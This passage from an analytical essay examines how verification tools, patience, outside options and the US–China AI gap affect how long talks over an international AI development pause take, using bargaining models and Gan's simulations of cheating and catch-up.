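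Verification can also slow talks by making a deal last longer, which gives a government more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose the better version of a deal gives a government 2 more units of benefit each month than the worse one, and the government loses 4 units each month without a deal. If the deal will last six months, the better version is worth 12 more units in total, so holding out for it is worthwhile for at most three months. If the deal will last 36 months, the better version is worth 72 more units, and holding out is worthwhile for up to 18 months.

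These are limits rather than forecasts, because the other side may give in on the first day. They assume that a late deal still runs for its full length. If the deal must end on a fixed date, each month of delay also uses up a month of the better terms, and the limits fall to two and 12 months.

### What past talks suggest

Fearon's main evidence comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s the United States insisted that arms control would be unenforceable without inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. Much of the bargaining was not serious, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more interested in winning public support than in reaching an agreement. This fits the prediction that governments don't negotiate seriously over terms they can't enforce.

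But Fearon thinks the terms were a bigger obstacle than monitoring even then. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, thinks most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine. If so, there may have been no deal that both sides preferred to the arms race.

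The SALT I talks are a better test because satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem. The two sides still needed two and a half years, mainly because they disagreed over how many missile defenses to allow and where, which missiles to count, and what limits to set. By contrast, negotiators wrote the 1974 threshold test ban in five weeks, although nobody had settled how to measure an explosion across a border. The treaty may have been easier to write because neither government expected to enforce it soon, but the American negotiator Ifft gave other reasons for the speed.

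In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community repeatedly let the American deadline pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The American concession in the Chernobyl talks also came at the last moment. A political window could work like one of these deadlines, but only if both governments believed it was about to close.

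None of this shows how much time better verification adds or saves. Talks become serious mostly when the parties think they can enforce a deal, so a history of serious talks will make verification look less important than it is. Fearon also acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics can cause delay, and that his model allows only two versions of a deal. When negotiators can also choose deals between the two, some models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. His broader comparison is still suggestive. Territorial disputes, where a settlement may last for generations, often go on for years, whereas governments quickly agree on temporary measures such as intervening together in currency markets.

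### When ready tools would save time

A crisis speeds up talks if it raises the harm from delay by a larger factor than it raises the value of better terms. In the illustration, if each month without a deal did 24 units of harm instead of 4, it would be worth holding out for the better version of a 36-month deal for only three months instead of 18. But a crisis that revealed how powerful AI had become might also make an advantage in the deal more valuable. If that value also rose sixfold, the limit would still be 18 months. Delay also has to hurt both sides. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after three days of talks, but only Syria was facing air strikes.

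The same figures can be used to compare the two effects of verification. Suppose tested tools save negotiators four months of work on inspection rules but also make both sides expect the deal to last longer. If each month of delay causes a loss of 4, adding more than eight months to the deal's expected life makes it worth holding out for more than four extra months, which is longer than the tools save. If each month causes a loss of 24, the deal's expected life would have to grow by more than 48 months to have the same effect. Ready tools are therefore most likely to shorten talks in a severe crisis. In calmer times, their main effect may be that the two sides argue about terms instead of inspections.

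The time saved also depends on how negotiators organize the talks. If one team spends four months on inspection rules while another spends six on the cap, finishing the inspection rules early does not bring the signing forward. Finishing them early does help when leaders can't set the cap until they know what inspectors can check.

Governments could instead start with a short deal, since less would depend on its terms. The scramble plan allows two to four weeks to negotiate a three-month deal. In the illustration, getting the better version of such a deal is worth up to six weeks of delay, so the plan's timetable looks optimistic unless a crisis makes delay at least twice as harmful. The Iranian talks fit the pattern of shorter deals taking less time to negotiate. The six-month deal took six weeks and the long-term one took another 20 months, with the same inspectors available throughout.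 The long-term deal also covered more, so its length was probably not the only reason it took longer.

A short deal loses this advantage if both sides expect to renew it on the same terms. They have as much reason to argue over a three-month deal that they expect to renew for three years as over a three-year deal. Negotiators could reduce the problem by stating that the first terms set no precedent, or by making some terms change automatically at each renewal. But earlier terms tend to influence later bargaining regardless of the deal's wording, and every renewal gives each side another chance to hold out for better terms.

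Governments could also settle the terms before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-to-use treaties, with parts that negotiators can add or remove to suit the emergency. Their example is an American-led draft amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of industrial gases. The draft was ready years before it had political support, so governments could agree relatively quickly on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues think it helps that governments can discuss such texts under little pressure.

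Fearon's model suggests that talks held before a crisis could drag on, because delay does little harm and each side can hold out for better terms. These early talks would probably make more progress on a rule for setting a cap than on a specific number. For instance, the two governments could agree that any emergency cap will start at the level of the strongest model already on public sale, without knowing which country will have made it. They would argue less over a rule if neither could be sure whom it would favor.

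Fearon notes that earlier agreements and shared rules can create focal points, which are solutions that both sides expect each other to accept. Verification tools could do the same. If American and Chinese engineers had already tested a way to confirm that a data center was only running existing models, a temporary halt to training would be an obvious first offer. Engineers who wanted to speed up a crisis deal might therefore do better to finish one simple check than to develop ten at once. The risk is that leaders would then want a cap that the check couldn't verify.

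## Which side gains by delaying talks

Even when two governments both want a pause, one may prefer to sign later. A side gains from delay if waiting hurts it less than it hurts its rival, or if its prospects without a deal are improving. In an AI race, one country may have the first advantage and its rival the second, and either advantage could shift to the other side within months.

### Patience and outside options

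In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining over time. Two people bargain over how to divide a prize. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, but the delay makes the prize worth less to both. There is no final round, so neither can end the talks with a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each round of delay cuts its value by 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B. When A makes an offer, B will accept anything at least as good as refusing and making its own offer a round later. The same applies to A when B makes the offer. Only one pair of offers satisfies both conditions. If A goes first, it keeps about 71 and B gets 29. B could get 36 by refusing and making the next offer, but the delay would reduce the value of that share to 29. If B were as patient as A, A could keep only about 53.

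Impatience hurts B here even though the two settle immediately. Real negotiators often wait, partly because they don't know how much the other side will accept. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, by Leventoğlu and Tarar, studies a state whose cost of war is unknown to its rival. A low first offer need not lead to war if that state is patient enough to make a counteroffer. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany first demanded the whole French Congo and eventually accepted much less without a fight.

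Leventoğlu and Tarar expect leaders to be less patient if they may soon lose power or if their rivals are mobilizing during the talks. An American president with two years left in office may therefore be less patient than a Chinese leader with no fixed term.

A good outside option also gets a side better terms, but only if it is worth more than what that side would get from bargaining anyway. B already gets 29, so being able to walk away with 20 would not help it. If B could walk away with 40, A would have to offer 40.

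A side has a reason to delay talks if its outside option is improving. Suppose everything at stake is worth 100, a race would destroy 20 percent of it, and the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. The bargaining range for the leader's share is then 56 to 76. If the leader's chance falls to 60 percent over the next year, the range will drop to 48 to 68. If the two sides always settle in the middle, the follower's share will rise from 34 to 42, so it gains by waiting unless it loses more than 8 from the delay.

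The expected change also affects what the follower will accept today. If the follower would lose 3 by waiting a year, it has no reason to take less than 39 now, and the leader can keep at most 61 instead of 66. The leader still does better with 61 than by racing, so the two can sign immediately, but on terms that already reflect part of next year's balance.

### What each side can do while they talk

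Both sides normally keep developing AI during talks. The leader builds stronger models, while the follower does its own research and learns from the leader's. The leader can also hide its strongest models, and the follower can hide its chips.

Hidden chips become a bigger problem the longer talks last. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a state that can hide 1 percent of the world's compute today could hide four times as much computing power in a year, even if its hidden share stayed at 1 percent. An early chip count would limit this, but a follower gaining from the delay would have little reason to allow one.

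Without working verification, neither side can offer a pause that the other would trust, so a follower that stalls isn't turning down a pause it could rely on. The leader has to keep racing to protect its position. If tested tools were available, either side could propose a pause that both could soon start checking, and a rival that kept stalling would be giving up an alternative to the race.

Ready-made verification helps the side that is losing ground most, because that side can try to settle before its position gets worse. This is the leader if the gap is closing and the follower if the gap is widening. The side that is gaining may want to slow the verification work, for example by asking for another year of tests. Its rival would find it hard to tell such a request from honest caution.

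Delay favors the follower much more if the leader stops first as a gesture of good faith. The follower then only has to prolong the talks for its catch-up time, the months it takes to reach the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and has a catch-up time of 12 months, so it could talk for a year and then negotiate as an equal.

Catch-up takes twice as long as the original lag because the follower makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and this learning slows as the gap shrinks. It closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the last part of the catch-up depends on the follower's own research.

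Pausing first could still make the world safer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause. But these figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. A leader that wanted to pause first could limit its exposure by announcing a short pause that ends unless the rival joins.

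### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap measure how long it took a Chinese model to match an American model's performance. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. NDTV reports a similar study by the UK's AI Security Institute, and CFR, an American think tank, quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek's estimate of its own position. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest figure.

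| Source | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK institute, in NDTV | Leading open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK institute, in NDTV | Leading open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
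| Ahmed | Outlook in late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

These sources disagree about both the size of the gap and its trend. The British study found that China was catching up, while The Decoder reports that CAISI found the gap widening. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software, so the measured gap depends heavily on which tests are used.

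A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, shows the same problem. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of front-end coding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed all 41 attempts to take full control of a target program, while the best models averaged 20 successes. For governments worried about security, the hacking results probably matter more than the coding results.

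Some reports compare scores instead of dates. Business Today (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. Chinese state media outlet China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how hard the last few points are to gain. When the best models approach the top of a test, their scores converge even if one is much better at harder work.

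Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average. CAISI (2026) judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. This is some evidence for a gap at the short end, but Epoch compared open and closed models rather than countries.

Four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI, with no clear trend. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported in September that Chinese companies were gaining through efficiency. By late November, Ahmed was warning that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could set them back. Estimates of the lag mostly cover released models, so they may miss part of the American lead.

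When the evidence is this mixed, both governments can believe that delay helps them. Washington can cite CAISI's trend and Beijing the British one, and each may then wait for better terms. A measure of the gap that both sides trusted might shorten the talks, though whichever side it showed losing ground would probably dispute it.

A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. The Institute for Progress says that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, so an eight-month lead means roughly a threefold advantage. If the doubling time halved, the same lead would mean a ninefold advantage. A leader that expects progress to accelerate may therefore gain by waiting, even if its lead stays at eight months.

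### The gap in computing power

The institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. The gap in production is larger, at 50 to 100 times, because export controls have kept China from buying the best chipmaking equipment.

China makes up part of the difference with foreign chips. The institute lists the sources as approved American sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be producing chips for Chinese front companies, and rented cloud computing. The White House has said Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service.

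The compute gap could therefore widen quickly if Washington closed these routes. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, and the United States adds 30 units over the next year. If China could add only what it produces itself, a fiftieth to a hundredth of the American amount, it would end the year with 1.3 to 1.6 units. The United States would then have 25 to 31 times as much compute as China, up from 10 times. The November restrictions on chips rented abroad are a step toward closing these routes, but their effect will depend on enforcement.

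A lead in compute does not produce a proportional lead in models. The institute thinks a compute advantage of well over 100 times would add only several months to a developer's lead. It also says developers may be reducing the compute needed for a given result by a factor of at least ten each year. At that rate, even if China got no more chips, it could in a year train a model that today would need ten times the compute it has.

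### Why a pause gets harder to hold

Time also matters after the two sides sign. Gan assumes companies keep adding chips during a pause even though they have stopped developing stronger models. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than one that starts on the first day, but the leader's best model hasn't improved. The follower therefore needs less time to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

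With the payoffs from Gan's example, the deal becomes less valuable as the window shrinks.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Each side's gain over racing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | −0.30 |

A 32 percent chance of timely detection still deters cheating throughout, but monitors have less time to detect it, so they need to search more intensively. The extra cost uses up the gain from the pause, and cooperation can be supported only until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be supported until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

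Cooperation becomes unsustainable sooner when responses are slow. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.9. The limit is the same if the leader can restart immediately but compute doubles every three months instead of six.

Governments could write terms that keep the window for cooperation open longer. If the deal also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, the pause would be less dangerous and so worth more to both sides, and Gan estimates that cooperation would then be supportable until month 25.5. By the same logic, a freeze on new chips would stop the window from shrinking, but it would also preserve the American advantage in compute and add to China's fear of being stuck in second place.

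These dates hold only if passing the leader's frozen model is enough to gain a strategic advantage. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. This breakout would not be decisive if only that milestone mattered. The shrinking window matters most if a country could use a temporary lead, for instance to disable its rival's systems.

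### What delay before a pause would change

Gan's model starts when the pause does, so it doesn't show how long governments should negotiate first. Growing compute has a different effect before a pause than during one, because the leader's models are still improving too. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate and the follower's lag stays the same, starting the pause next year should give about as long a response window as starting it now. Delay shortens the window if the follower reduces its lag or gains a larger share of compute.

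Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader shows how the two combine. With Gan's growth rates, catch-up time in months at the start of a pause is

12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−*L*/12)) ÷ √*c*]

where *L* is the follower's lag in months and *c* is its compute as a share of the leader's. A follower six months behind with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. The deal needs a window of 6.9 months at the baseline monitoring cost, so it could not start. At half the cost it needs only about 3.4 months, so it could, although the same calculation suggests that it would hold for only about five months.

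The next table gives the smallest lag at which a pause could start. Gan calculates the first three figures at the baseline cost, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Lag needed at the baseline monitoring cost | Lag needed at half that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months | 4.3 months |
| Half | 7.3 months | 2.9 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months | 2.0 months |
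| A tenth | 2.9 months | 1.3 months |

With a tenth of America's compute and a lag of four to nine months, China would be far enough behind for a pause to start at either monitoring cost. If talks dragged on until China had half of America's compute and was seven months behind, a pause could start only at the lower cost. These thresholds rest on Gan's illustrative payoffs and aren't deadlines for real talks, but they suggest that early spending on verification could give negotiators more time before the two sides become too evenly matched for a pause.

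A follower can gain only so much by waiting. It gets better terms as it catches up, but if it gets too close, no measures that both sides accept can deter cheating. They then race, which is worse for both. A follower that prefers a pause to a race would want to sign before that point, but it can't know exactly where it is.

Rivals with equal models and compute could still make a deal if a breakout took long enough to become decisive. If that took 12 months of full-speed progress, Gan's deal would hold for 12.4 months. If it took only six, the deal could not start at the baseline cost.

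### Widening the lead or dealing now

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to widen its AI lead so that it has leverage in talks and time to strengthen defenses and shift compute to safety. It recommends tightening chip controls, protecting models from theft, and stopping distillation, which an industry estimate suggests would add about seven months to the lead. In the best case, the institute thinks the lead could grow from eight months to more than two years.

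That looks optimistic. Eight months plus seven is 15, so chip controls would have to add at least nine more. The institute also acknowledges that China could erase much of the lead by stealing a model.

Gan's results somewhat support the emphasis on distillation. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Gan doesn't consider the cost or feasibility of either measure.

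A wider lead can also make a deal harder to keep, because unequal shares of control give the follower more reason to cheat. If the leader expects to win 60 percent of control in a race instead of 50 percent, cooperation in Gan's example can be supported only until month 2.9. A wider lead would lengthen catch-up time, which would make a deal easier to keep, but the model doesn't link the two effects.

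The case for dealing now is that the United States already has a large lead and could lose it. Suppose a deal today would give it an outcome worth 66 out of 100. A year of successful controls would raise that to 70, but a theft or a Chinese breakthrough would lower it to 50. Waiting is better only if the chance of such a setback is below 20 percent. If another year of racing also carries a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything, the chance of a setback must be below about 10 percent.

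This comparison assumes that Washington could verify a deal signed today. If it can't, it makes more sense for Washington to keep protecting its lead while engineers build verification tools, as the institute recommends. The choice becomes harder once the tools are ready, because waiting then means giving up a usable deal for the chance of a better one.

China also has to agree, and a large American lead gives it a reason to hold out for better terms. The Soviet Union similarly put off strategic arms talks until it had built up its own forces. Chip controls give Beijing a reason to sign only if Washington would relax them in return for a deal.

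Relaxing the controls would shorten the response window. If China stayed seven months behind but went from a tenth of America's compute to a quarter, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about nine under Gan's formula. A pause could still begin at the baseline monitoring cost, but it would be shorter. Cheaper monitoring could make up for the lost time, so ready-made verification might let Washington offer chips it would otherwise have to withhold.
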